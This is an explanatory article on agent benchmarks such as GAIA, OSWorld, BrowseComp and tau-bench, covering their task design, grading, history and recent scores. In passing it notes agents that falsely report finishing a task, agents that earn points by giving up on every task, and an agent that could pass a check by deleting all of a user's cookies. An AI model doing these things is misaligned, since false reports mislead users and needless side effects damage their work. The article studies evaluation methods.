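# Open-ended agent benchmarks: GAIA, OSWorld and the testing of assistants on the web and on real computers

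## What makes an agent benchmark open-ended?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI systems. For a long time, benchmarks for language models, the programs that read and produce text, were lists of questions. The model wrote an answer and the tester compared it with a key. More recent benchmarks often test agents instead. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, repeatedly acting and observing the result until it stops. Its tasks resemble errands, such as looking up the enrolment of a clinical trial or returning a purchase to a shop.

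An open-ended agent benchmark sets a goal on the web or on a whole computer and lets the agent choose its own steps and tools, whereas a fixed-tool benchmark limits the agent to a list of functions that the test defines. Two tests established the main open-ended designs. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2024) consists of questions that have one short answer but usually take several steps of browsing, reading or calculating to reach. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a working computer and checks the state of the machine afterwards.

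### One errand, two ways

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book the cheapest train from Leeds to York on Friday that arrives before ten. A language model cannot do this alone, because it answers one prompt and stops, and it keeps no memory between prompts. It becomes an agent when combined with a scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and action loop.

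In the simpler arrangement, the railway company offers an API (application programming interface), a set of functions through which one program can use another. The scaffold gives the model a description of two functions, say `search_trains(from, to, date)` and `book_ticket(train_id, passenger, card_id)`. The model then writes a tool call, a line of structured text that names a function and gives its arguments. The call has no effect until the scaffold runs the function. The scaffold then adds the result, perhaps a list of six trains with times and prices, to the text that the model reads next. The model picks a train and books it with a second call, so the errand takes two steps.

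An agent given a browser instead has to find the railway's website, close a cookie notice, type a station name into a field that suggests four similar ones, open a calendar, click on the right Friday and notice that the cheapest fare requires a discount card. At each step the scaffold sends the model the text of the page or a picture of the screen, the model writes an action, and the scaffold carries it out. Two steps have become twenty or thirty, and a wrong date early on spoils everything after it. The agent may also report that it has finished when it hasn't. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, uses a flight booking as an example. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The full record of the run, including everything the agent saw, wrote and did, is called its trajectory.

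The terms for the parts of an agent are not yet settled. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, grew out of one researcher's complaint that nobody at a major conference explained "harness" and "scaffold" the same way. Some people use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, while others use one word for everything except the model. The broad sense of "scaffold" is enough for reading benchmark results. More importantly, Anthropic points out that any evaluation of an agent measures the model and its scaffold together.

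### How fixed-tool benchmarks work

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard has some of the plainest examples. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, an adaptation of the leaderboard for another testing framework, shows one item in full. A user has a die that lands on six in 60% of rolls and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in twenty rolls. The model receives this question and a description of one function, `calc_binomial_probability`, which takes a number of trials, a number of successes and a probability. The correct call has n=20, k=5 and p=0.6. The function does the arithmetic, so the item tests only whether the model can extract the right arguments from the question.

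Running thousands of different functions for such a test would be laborious, so *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil, Mao and colleagues, checks the structure of each call. It parses the call into a syntax tree, which represents how a piece of code fits together. Other parts of the leaderboard involve several steps and memory, or test whether the model refrains from acting when it should.

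*API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) implements 73 working APIs, from weather forecasts to image generation, and includes 314 dialogues written by annotators, containing 753 API calls. At the easiest level, the model is given descriptions of the APIs it needs. At the next level, it does not know which APIs exist and must send keywords to a search function, which returns the description that matches best. At the hardest level, it must also plan how to break a complex request into a chain of searches and calls. A call counts as correct if it performs the same database queries or changes as the annotator's call and returns the same result.

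A simulated customer and a rulebook enter with Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*. Their agent works for a shop or an airline. It talks to a customer, whom a second language model plays, and it must follow a policy document while it reads and changes the company's database through listed functions. In one task a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for the cheapest versions. If she can have only one of the two, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The conversation can run in many ways, but only one final database is right. The score for a run is

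r = r_action × r_output,

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the two amounts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that even a run with r = 1 may have broken a rule, for instance if the agent issued the return without first asking the customer to confirm it.

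### What a closed test does well

Control is the most obvious advantage. The retail agent in τ-bench has fifteen functions, seven of which can change the database, and the same call on the same database always has the same effect. When a run fails, a researcher can look through a short list of calls for the mistake. Li and colleagues even recorded what the search engines returned at one moment and wrote those results into the functions, so that every later model would receive the same ones.

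Resetting a small database also takes almost no effort, so it is practical to repeat tasks and measure reliability. Yao and colleagues proposed measuring it with pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs. For an agent with six successes in eight runs and k = 3, the estimate is 20/56, or about 36%. The older measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 100% for the same agent, because with only two failures any three runs include a success. A company that wants customers to use the agent would care about pass^k.

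Grading is exact, fast and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it requires a lot of preparation from the designers. Yao and colleagues had to make sure that each customer instruction allowed only one outcome, so they ran every retail task more than forty times and checked those with few or no successes. Li and colleagues discarded 21.5% of the 400 dialogues their annotators had written. A single permitted outcome can still be too narrow. Anthropic reports that on a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better result for the customer, which the test marked as a failure.

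### The objection from GAIA

Mialon and colleagues criticized earlier tests of assistants, including API-Bank, on more basic grounds. They wrote that closed environments "risk evaluating how well the assistants have learned to use specific APIs" instead of something more general. In the train example, an agent that does well with `book_ticket` may have learned how function descriptions work but very little about getting someone to York.

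This is a hypothesis, and they gave no measurement for it in that passage, but it can be tested. If it is right, agents that score equally well on fixed-tool tests should score differently once those tools are removed, and some of the rankings should change. If the rankings stay the same, the cheaper fixed-tool tests would be enough for most purposes.

The objection also fits some benchmarks better than others. It closely describes APIBench, another of its targets, which tests how well a system calls one particular set of APIs. It fits API-Bank less well, because at the two harder levels the model has to search for the functions before it can see them. τ-bench came later, and when Yao and colleagues examined its failed runs, they found that agents struggled with the company's rules, reasoning over its database and customers who wanted several things at once, all difficulties that would exist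 on a website too.

GAIA's tasks require nothing on a website beyond clicks, so none involves uploading a file, posting a comment or booking a meeting. Mialon and colleagues wanted to avoid spamming real sites, and they refer readers who care about such actions to closed environments. Buying the train ticket would therefore fall outside GAIA, though a fixed-tool test can easily include it.

The boundary between open-ended and closed benchmarks is also less clear than it was in 2023. The software package for Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* lists a fourth version with a web-search category. The test still supplies the search function, but the results come from a live search service. The tools are therefore closed while the information they return is open, and it helps to consider the two separately.

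### What the agent sees, what it may do and where it acts

Designers of open-ended tests have to decide what the agent observes. One option is text, usually the HTML code of a web page. Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 1,135 elements per page on the sites they collected for *Mind2Web*, and used a small model to pick out the promising ones before a large model read them. Another option is the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the screen that software makers provide for screen readers. A screenshot is closest to what a person sees, but the agent then has to work out exactly where a button is. *OSWorld* (Xie and colleagues) offers both the screenshot and the tree. According to Anthropic, extracting the text is more efficient for summarising a Wikipedia article, while screenshots are more efficient for finding a laptop case on Amazon, where the full page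 code is enormous. An agent that reasons well but clicks badly will look much better with text than with screenshots, so this decision partly determines which ability the score reflects.

Benchmark designers have openly disagreed about which actions to allow an agent. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, allowed two kinds, searching for a phrase and choosing a button by its label, and argued that such high-level actions scale better and transfer better to real sites than individual mouse clicks. Xie and colleagues objected that earlier web tests left out ordinary actions, such as right-clicking or holding down the control key to select several items, and that this limits what an agent can learn. Their agent writes short Python commands, such as `click(300, 540)`, that cover the whole mouse and keyboard and can go inside loops. It can also wait, declare the task finished, or declare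 it impossible, which is the correct response to some tasks. GAIA prescribes no set of actions and lets the builder of the scaffold decide whether an agent can search, run code or open a spreadsheet.

An agent may act on the live web, on self-hosted copies of websites, or in a virtual machine. The live web has real content that keeps changing. Self-hosted copies are working websites that the researchers run on their own machines. *WebArena* (2023) uses them to avoid CAPTCHAs (puzzles that sites use to block automated visitors) and pages that change between tests. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. The tester can return it to a snapshot, a saved state, before every run, and the agent's mistakes do no damage outside it.

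In practice, where an agent acts and how freely it can act depend on each other. An agent with full control of a mouse and keyboard on the live web could send real emails or spend real money, so designers must either enclose the environment or restrict the agent's actions. OSWorld allows free action in an enclosed environment, while GAIA uses the live web and restricts what the agent can do.

### From MiniWoB to OSWorld

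Work on these benchmarks began before language models were good enough to serve as agents. For *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) had crowdworkers write questions and demonstrate with keyboard and mouse how to answer them on real websites, then stored the web traffic so that a program could practise offline. Much of the follow-up work used MiniWoB, the platform's collection of small, simplified pages, where a task rarely went beyond a single screen. In 2022, WebShop offered 1.18 million real products in a single simulated shop, with instructions that could take an agent through many pages. Mind2Web followed in 2023 with 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, but Deng and colleagues stored the sites as snapshots and had the agent predict the next action in a sequence that a person had recorded. Xie and colleagues later objected that tests built on recorded demonstrations penalise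 an agent that finds a different correct route. WebArena, released a month after Mind2Web, had sites that responded to the agent's actions, and one of its tasks runs from Wikipedia to a map to a code repository. In late 2023, GAIA replaced enclosed websites with the open web and checked only the final answer. In 2024, OSWorld extended testing from the browser to the whole desktop, where an agent may have to carry work from a web page into a spreadsheet and then into an email.

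## How does GAIA test an assistant without naming its tools?

GAIA lets the builder of the scaffold choose the tools, so it has no expected sequence of function calls to check and grades only the short final answer. Its designers therefore had to write questions that an agent is unlikely to answer correctly without doing the work.

### Hard to answer, easy to check

Mialon and colleagues compare this design to proof of work, in which a computer must solve a laborious problem whose solution another computer can verify almost instantly. An early version, proposed in 1993 to deter junk mail, would have required the sender's computer to complete a small calculation for every message, a burden only for people sending messages in bulk. GAIA questions are also much slower to answer than to check. One annotator took eight minutes to find the enrolment of a particular clinical trial, but a program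 can instantly compare that number with the agent's answer.

GAIA's answers are only a few words long, so they can be graded without a human or model judge. People can judge longer work, such as a report or a plan, but this gets slower and takes more expertise as the work becomes more complex. Using a language model as the judge is cheaper, but Mialon and colleagues objected that the judge has to be stronger than the system it grades, so it can't evaluate the newest models, and that it may have subtle biases, such as preferring whichever answer it reads first.

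Mialon and colleagues also wanted the questions to be easy for people. They chose tasks that are simple to understand but tedious to carry out, because they thought AI systems still lacked an ordinary person's robustness on such tasks. Many other researchers were looking for harder exams in response to results like GPT-4's on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it, while non-specialists score 34.5%.

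### Writing the 466 questions

The researchers wrote an initial set of questions, then gave them and a set of instructions to paid annotators from the data-labelling company Surge AI, who wrote more. Apart from a few self-contained puzzles, each question needed a source of truth, such as a Wikipedia article or an attached document. The answer had to be a number or a few words, and it could not change over time or appear on the internet in plain text. The researchers later told annotators to check that the source website did not prohibit automated access.

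The plain-text rule is one reason many questions combine sources. One comes with a photograph of a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as reported by Wikipedia in 2020. The agent has to take one figure from the photograph and another from the article, and the answer, +4.6, appears in neither. The question includes the year because somebody may edit the article, and without a date two different answers could both be correct.

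Most of the work went into finding ambiguities like this one. Two further annotators independently answered each of 623 draft questions. A draft was valid if both reached the designer's answer, or if one did and the other had made a mistake. Only 68% of the drafts were valid as first written, and 47% at the hardest level. The researchers repaired or dropped the rest. They estimate that each question took about two hours of annotator time, including validation and repairs, or more than 900 hours for the final 466. The time required helps explain why GAIA is so much smaller than MMLU, which has close to 15,000 questions.

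The questions have three levels of difficulty:

- Level 1 (146 questions) generally needs at most one tool and no more than five steps.
- Level 2 (245 questions) takes roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools.
- Level 3 (75 questions) has no upper limit on either, and Mialon and colleagues describe it as suited to a "near perfect general assistant".

Mialon and colleagues assigned the difficulty levels from the steps and tools that the annotators reported, so the levels reflect how people solved the questions. They also used these reports to count 355 questions that required web browsing, 154 that required code or calculation, 138 that involved images, sound or video, and 129 that required opening files such as PDFs and spreadsheets. An agent may not need all of these abilities, for instance if its model can already supply a fact that the annotator looked up.

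### One question from start to finish

A Level 1 question asks for the actual enrolment in a clinical trial on *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in acne patients from January to May 2018, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The annotator who wrote the question recorded eight steps. The first four were to search Google for "nih", click through to the NIH site, search there for "h pylori acne", and narrow the results to clinical trials. The other four were to open the matching trial, confirm its dates, switch to a tabular view, and scroll down to the actual enrolment, which was 90. Two other people then had to answer the question independently, and the one whose response Mialon and colleagues reproduce also found 90. Eight steps is more than the guideline for Level 1 allows, so the boundaries between levels are loose.

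The scaffold sends the agent the question and a standard instruction to report its thoughts and end with a line that starts "FINAL ANSWER". The agent may then use its tools in any way it can, such as following the annotator's route, going straight to the trial registry, or writing a program to query the registry. If the last line contains 90, the agent gets the point. An agent that found the right trial but copied a different figure from the page would get nothing.

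### Matching the answer

The standard instruction also sets rules for the form of the answer. Unless the question specifies otherwise, numbers should have no commas or units, names should have no articles or abbreviations, and lists should have commas between the items. The program that checks the answer then applies what Mialon and colleagues call a quasi-exact match. The differences in form that it ignores depend on whether the correct answer is a number, a string of words or a list.

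GAIA's checker tolerates some differences in formatting. On a question about a spreadsheet of sales from a fast-food chain, GPT-4 wrote a short program to add up the food items and answered "$89706.00". The answer key in the version that Mialon and colleagues published in 2024 has 89706.00, without the dollar sign. The checker accepted the answer, though an exact string comparison would have marked it wrong. It also accepted "Orange, White" against a key of "orange, white" on a question about the colours of an object in the film *Goldfinger*.

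Names are riskier to grade by matching letters. Another question is about the city where certain Vietnamese specimens ended up, and the key is "Saint Petersburg". The title of the catalogue that GPT-4 found in its search spells it "St. Petersburg". If an agent copied that spelling, the checker would probably reject the answer even though the city was right. This would be a false negative, a run marked as failed although the agent did the task. The designers anticipated this and told the agent to give the name without abbreviations. That makes the grading fairer, but it also makes part of the score depend on following formatting instructions. Mialon and colleagues report that models at the level of GPT-4 followed the format easily.

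### The scores of 2023

People answered 92% of the questions correctly. GPT-4 with plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT browse, read links or calculate, reached 15%. Without plugins, GPT-4 got 9.1% of Level 1 and 2.6% of Level 2, and no system solved any Level 3 questions. The researchers also typed the questions into a search engine and looked for the answer on the first page of results. This worked for 7.4% of Level 1 and for no questions at higher levels, which is good evidence that they had written most of the questions so that a simple search wouldn't answer them.

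GAIA's human score of 92% is somewhat inflated. Mialon and colleagues took it from the annotators who validated the questions, and counted only valid questions. A question was valid only if at least one of its two annotators reached the designer's answer, so the score could not have fallen below 50%. A score of 92% implies that one of the two annotators was wrong on about 16% of the valid questions. The annotators were all based in the US and were better educated than most people; the large majority had university degrees. Still, the score shows that an attentive person could answer these questions without specialist knowledge, typically in 7 minutes at Level 1 and 18 at Level 3.

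The 15% for GPT-4 is uncertain for a different reason. At the time, no API gave access to GPT-4 with plugins, so the researchers entered the questions into ChatGPT by hand. For each question, they chose either a mode that could run code or up to three plugins, based on their best guess about what it required. They called the result an "oracle" estimate because it shows how GPT-4 might have done if it had always picked suitable tools itself. Nobody could reproduce it exactly either, since plugins kept changing or disappearing from the store, and OpenAI temporarily withdrew its own browsing tool because it could get around paywalls.

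In the original paper's best AI result, people chose the tools, a job GAIA was meant to leave to the assistant. AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 select tools automatically, got 14.4% of Level 1 but only 0.4% of Level 2, where GPT-4 did better with no tools. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the way AutoGPT called the model was at fault. AutoGPT's result was still the more realistic measure of an assistant working alone in 2023.

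### What the designers conceded

GAIA's greatest limitation is that it does not grade how an agent reaches its answer. A lucky guess counts as much as careful research, and so does a correct answer reached through mistaken reasoning. Mialon and colleagues argued that this matters less than on a multiple-choice exam, where a guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time, and that anyone can read the agent's reasoning afterwards. But they saw no simple way to grade the reasoning, because there are many ways to reach the same answer. A wrong answer also does not show whether the error came from the browser, the image reader or the model itself.

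All the questions are in standard English, and many depend on English web pages. The researchers note that 80% of the world's population does not speak English and that about half of the web is in other languages, so a high score is weak evidence of how useful an assistant would be to most people. The questions are also more specific than ordinary requests. Someone curious about the clinical trial probably wouldn't specify the months and the website, and a good assistant would handle the vaguer question by citing its sources or choosing the most trustworthy one. GAIA cannot test this because it requires a single correct answer. Its web tasks also involve only reading and clicking.

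Finally, GAIA's questions become less useful over time, because web pages disappear and the questions and answers can end up in the training data for new models. Mialon and colleagues wrote that "static benchmarks are broken benchmarks in the making" and suggested removing broken questions and adding new ones every year. The successor on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* has new questions and also adds unclear instructions, changing conditions and deadlines.

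### Where GAIA stands in 2026

To keep the benchmark useful for longer, the researchers published the answers to only some of the questions. There are now 165 questions in a public validation set and 301 in a test set with hidden answers. The validation set is now of little use for comparing systems. Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* describes validation results as "no longer informative" and accepts only test results.

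Scores on the two sets can differ. In an older result, *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (October 2025) reported that a system built by a team at the Chinese retailer Jingdong scored 75.2% on the validation set but 67.1% on the hidden one. Developers can try many designs on questions with known answers and keep whatever works, which would produce a gap like this even if nobody cheated. With so few questions, the eight-point gap could also be chance. The validation score also fell from 75.2% to 58.8% when the team replaced Google with Bing. Princeton HAL, a project that runs agents itself and records their costs, lists a best result of 64.85% on the same 165 validation questions in its *GAIA Benchmark*, from a general-purpose scaffold with a 2025 model.

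An entry from the company CustomGPT.ai scored 93.36% on the hidden set in June 2026. The company's announcement, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), reports 281 correct answers out of 301 and claims first place. Its Level 3 score is higher than the one Hugging Face gives by the equivalent of one question.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
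| People, 2023 | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 92% |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins, 2023 | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 15% |
| CustomGPT.ai, hidden test set, June 2026 | 97.9% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 93.4% |

The best agents have therefore caught up with the human baseline at every level without using the newest models. The entry from CustomGPT.ai lists GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, alongside two smaller models.

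GAIA no longer separates the strongest systems. Steel.dev, a site that collects leaderboard results, shows leading entries from spring 2026, most of them combinations of several models, scoring between about 90% and 92.4%. That is a difference of about seven correct answers on 301 questions. The sampling error on a score of 92% is around plus or minus three points, so the order of these entries could easily change with a different set of similar questions.

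GAIA is no longer a good way to find the best agent, but it can still help a developer compare weaker agents or find out how consistent an agent is. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* shows 15 agents with accuracies from 12.9% to 79.2% on GAIA. Short, exact answers also make it easy to run the same question repeatedly and check whether an agent is consistent. The project's combined measure of reliability includes this consistency and whether an agent's confidence matches its accuracy. An agent with 68.5% accuracy leads on that measure, narrowly ahead of the one with 79.2%, and an agent that answers only 25.7% of the questions comes fifth.

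### BrowseComp: writing the question backwards

OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) keeps GAIA's short answers but makes the search much harder. It has 1,266 questions, nearly three times as many as GAIA. According to *LakeQA* (2026), a question writer started with a known fact as the answer and added conditions until only that fact met them all.

Suppose the writer starts with a small music festival. The question might say that the founder had trained as a dentist, that rain cancelled the third edition, and that the designer of the first poster later illustrated a children's book. Each clue fits many festivals, but only one festival fits all three. Anyone who knows its name can confirm the clues in a few minutes, but the clues alone don't show what to search for first. GAIA questions, by contrast, often name the place to start, such as the NIH website or NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day.

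To make sure each question was hard, the writers then checked that five simple searches did not reveal the answer and that existing models failed to find it. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) lists these models as ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for long searches. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions. BrowseComp uses a model judge to compare the agent's answer with the key, so a harmless variant such as "St. Petersburg" should still be marked correct.

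A question written backwards from its answer may have other correct answers, a problem that GAIA's method mostly avoids. The writer knows that the festival meets every condition but can't check every other festival. GAIA's two extra annotators would often expose a second correct answer, but such a check is much less informative on a question that most people can't solve.

People find these questions very difficult. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of what BrowseComp scores mean, reports that trained annotators solved 30% of a sample of the questions. They could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. BrowseComp therefore differs from GAIA, where a low score would show that an agent lacks an ability most people have. Agents now score far above people on BrowseComp, and one plausible reason is that they can go through hundreds of pages without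 losing patience.

In OpenAI's first results, from 2025, the chat model GPT-4o with browsing scored 1.9% and Deep Research scored 51.5%. *SearchArt* (2026) lists later OpenAI models at 65.8% for GPT-5.2, 77.3% for GPT-5.3, 82.7% for GPT-5.4 and 84.4% for GPT-5.5. According to R&D World (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 reached 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents in June 2026. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of that model, lists it at 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 at 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4%.

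These differences are too small to rank the models. OpenRouter (2026), a company that sells access to many models, ran its own test of Claude Opus 5 in August and measured 89.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 86.2% to 91.3%. That interval is several times as wide as the gap between the three leaders in OpenAI's comparison. BrowseComp has reached the same state as GAIA in about half the time.

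### Searching or confirming

Models may also get high scores on BrowseComp partly because they already know some answers, rather than by searching for them. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models without any tools, giving each four attempts per question. One model, MiniMax M2.5, got 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions right at least once. The experiment included three other benchmarks, one of them GAIA, and every model scored at least 20% on each of the four. GAIA's rule against answers in plain text therefore no longer keeps models from knowing some of them.

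They then let the models search BrowseComp-Plus, a fixed collection of documents, after removing every page that supported the correct answer. The models' average score fell from 26.1% with no search at all to 6.2%. In ordinary runs on the same collection, more than half of the search queries used information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had found. The researchers conclude that agents often guess an answer from memory and use the web mainly to confirm it.

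Part of the fall in the experiment with missing pages may have occurred because some of the remaining documents looked relevant but were misleading. Forming a guess and checking it is also a sensible way to search. The finding still matters for interpreting the scores, because agents can easily check BrowseComp's answers too. A model that remembers many facts can therefore skip much of the search the benchmark was meant to require. GAIA is less exposed to this when the answer is an arbitrary number, since a model has little reason to guess that a trial enrolled 90 patients.

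To separate memory from search, the same researchers wrote 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. People solved 31% of these, almost the same share as on BrowseComp, so the answers seem about equally hard to find. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, 11 models scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp under the same scaffold. The ranking also changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 moving from last of the 11 on BrowseComp to sixth on the new questions.

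A second set of fresh questions gave a similar result. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was also a response to the leak of BrowseComp answers into public data. Its 800 questions, written by AI agents in English and Chinese, have answers that depend on information from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 46.2% correctly with web tools and 9.0% without them. Human checkers approved 87.8% of a sample of the questions, so some are probably faulty, but far too few to explain why the model got more than half wrong.

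## How does OSWorld test control of a whole computer?

GAIA and BrowseComp suit tasks that produce a short factual answer, which can be compared with an answer key. Many other tasks change something on a computer, such as updating a spreadsheet or getting an email ready to send, and produce no such answer. To test these, OSWorld starts the agent on a computer where somebody's work is already under way and inspects the machine afterwards.

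### One run in order

In one task, the user wants the agent to update a bookkeeping spreadsheet from a folder of recent receipts. Xie and colleagues wrote a configuration file for each task that controls the whole run. For this one, the run goes as follows:

1. The OSWorld software starts a virtual machine and restores it to a snapshot.
2. It downloads the spreadsheet and pictures of the receipts and copies them to the machine.
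3. It opens the spreadsheet in LibreOffice Calc, a free program similar to Excel.
4. It sends the agent the instruction and a first observation of the screen.
5. The agent writes an action, the software carries it out, and the agent receives a new observation. This continues until the agent declares that it has finished, gives up, or runs out of steps.
6. The software brings the spreadsheet window to the front and prepares the file for inspection.
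7. It copies the spreadsheet out of the virtual machine and downloads a correct version that the task's designers made.
8. The checker compares certain cells in the two spreadsheets and returns a score.

Steps 2 and 3 exist because people often ask for help in the middle of work, with several files and windows already open. A separate snapshot for every task would have recorded these situations exactly, but each snapshot takes up gigabytes. Xie and colleagues instead restore a shared snapshot and run a few setup commands on it, which gives 302 different starting states for the 369 tasks. OSWorld's documentation now lists the setting for giving a task its own snapshot as deprecated.

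For some tasks, the preparation in step 6 includes saving the open file, so an agent that made the right changes but did not save them may still pass.

### The formal model

Xie and colleagues describe a run as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing everything. The model has five parts, (S, O, A, T, R):

- **S**, the state space, contains every condition the computer could be in, including its files, settings, open windows and running programs.
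- **O**, the observation space, contains everything the agent could receive: the instruction together with a screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both.
- **A**, the action space, contains the mouse and keyboard commands and three special actions.
- **T**: S × A → S, the transition function, gives the next state for any state and action. Nobody writes this function down for a desktop, because the operating system and the applications determine what happens after a click.
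- **R**: S × A → [0, 1], the reward function, gives the score.

At step t the agent receives an observation o_t and chooses an action a_t. The computer then moves from state s_t to s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t), and the agent receives the next observation.

The process is partially observable because the screen shows only a little of the state. In the bookkeeping task, a receipt that the agent has not opened is part of the state but not of the observation. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent can't rely on the current observation alone, since it has to remember the amount on a receipt after closing the picture. The agents that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 could look back at only the three most recent observations and actions.

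The reward is zero until the last step, when it becomes 1 for a completed task or a decimal below 1 if the checker gives partial credit. The reward depends on the action as well as the state because some tasks are impossible, and the agent earns the point on those by declaring them impossible, whatever state the computer is in. In the NeurIPS version, Xie and colleagues add a set of goals G, making the reward r: S × A × G → [0, 1]. This is more exact because the same desktop can be right for one instruction and wrong for another.

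Real computers also change while the agent does nothing, which the model leaves out. For example, a program finishes loading, or a website replaces its front page. An agent that clicks too early may therefore get a different result than it would a few seconds later.

### Mouse, keyboard and three special actions

The agent's Python commands come from a library called pyautogui. The main actions are:

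| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| `moveTo(x, y)` | Moves the pointer to a point on the screen |
| `click(x, y)` | Clicks there |
| `dragTo(x, y)` | Drags to that point |
| `write('text')` | Types text |
| `press('enter')` | Presses one key |
| `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')` | Presses a combination of keys |
| `scroll(200)` | Scrolls up; a negative number scrolls down |
| `WAIT` | Lets time pass |
| `FAIL` | Declares the task impossible |
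| `DONE` | Declares the task finished |

The coordinates are in pixels, on a screen 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. To enter an amount in the bookkeeping sheet and save the file, an agent might write:

```python
pyautogui.click(412, 305)
pyautogui.write('19.50')
pyautogui.press('enter')
pyautogui.hotkey('ctrl', 's')
```

All four lines count as one step, because an action can contain several commands. In the 2024 experiments, an agent could therefore make far more than 15 clicks and keystrokes within the limit of 15 steps, provided it could plan a few moves without looking at the screen in between.

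OSWorld tests whether an agent can get work done on a computer, with or without the graphical interface. The agent can use menus and buttons, or it can open a terminal, a window that accepts typed commands. The 2024 instructions even gave it the machine's password for commands that need administrator rights. In one successful run, an agent extracted the subtitles from an episode of *Friends* by typing two commands to a video-processing program in the terminal. In another run, the agent was told to cut out part of a video using GIMP, an image editor, but it used a typed command instead.

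### The 369 tasks

The main set runs on Ubuntu, a version of the free operating system Linux. Linux had only about 3% of the desktop market in 2023, but Windows and macOS licences make it difficult to distribute a ready-made virtual machine. The applications are also free, and their open code and file formats make it easier to write checkers.

| Application | Tasks | Of these, impossible |
|---|---|---|
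| Several applications together | 101 | 1 |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 47 | 1 |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 47 | 0 |
| Chrome (web browser) | 46 | 3 |
| GIMP (image editor) | 26 | 10 |
| Ubuntu itself (files, settings, terminal) | 24 | 5 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 23 | 1 |
| VS Code (code editor) | 23 | 5 |
| VLC (media player) | 17 | 3 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | 1 |
| **All** | **369** | **30** |

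Xie and colleagues took most of the single-application tasks from forums, official manuals, TikTok videos and other sources where people ask for or give help with software. They preferred the ones with many views or votes. In one task, a user wants all their email accounts in a single inbox. In another, the user wants a bill attached to a draft email, but doesn't want the agent to send the draft. The researchers found few examples online that involved several applications, so they wrote many of the multi-application tasks themselves. In one of these, the agent has to find a new invoice on Google Drive and copy its table into a spreadsheet. They also adapted 84 tasks from earlier benchmarks, including Mind2Web and GAIA. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on the whole set.

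The 30 impossible tasks are deliberate, and come from real users who asked for a feature that the software had dropped or had never had. The correct response is `FAIL`, because an assistant is not much use if it searches the menus forever or claims to have switched on a feature that doesn't exist. But it is hard to be sure that a task is impossible when an agent can use a whole computer. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), an announcement from the group that maintains the benchmark, mentions a request to customise the background in VS Code. The designers had considered it impossible, but agents could do it by installing an extension.

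An agent can also earn points on these tasks by giving up too easily. One that answered `FAIL` to everything would score 30 out of 369, or about 8%. In the 2024 experiments, 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input scored lower than that.

### Checking for Amazon's cookies

OSWorld has 134 evaluation functions, because no single test could cover a spreadsheet, a browser setting and a video. A checker usually has one part, called a "getter", that fetches evidence from the machine or the internet, and a second part that decides whether the evidence meets the task's requirements.

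In one task, a user wants to clean up their computer by deleting any cookies that Amazon has saved. Cookies are small records that a website stores in the browser, for instance to keep a shopper logged in. In the simplified script that Xie and colleagues print, the getter retrieves the browser's cookie data from the virtual machine. The second function checks that data against a rule naming one domain, `.amazon.com`, and the agent passes if no cookies from that domain remain.

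This is sensible evidence, and it allows the agent to take any route, such as searching for Amazon in Chrome's privacy settings or deleting the records with a command. But the script does not check what else has changed. An agent that deleted every cookie in the browser would also pass, though the user would have to log in again on other sites. The rule would also miss a cookie from amazon.co.uk, which the user presumably wanted to delete too. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation functions do little to check for unnecessary damage, and that they found no efficient way to detect side effects on a complete computer.

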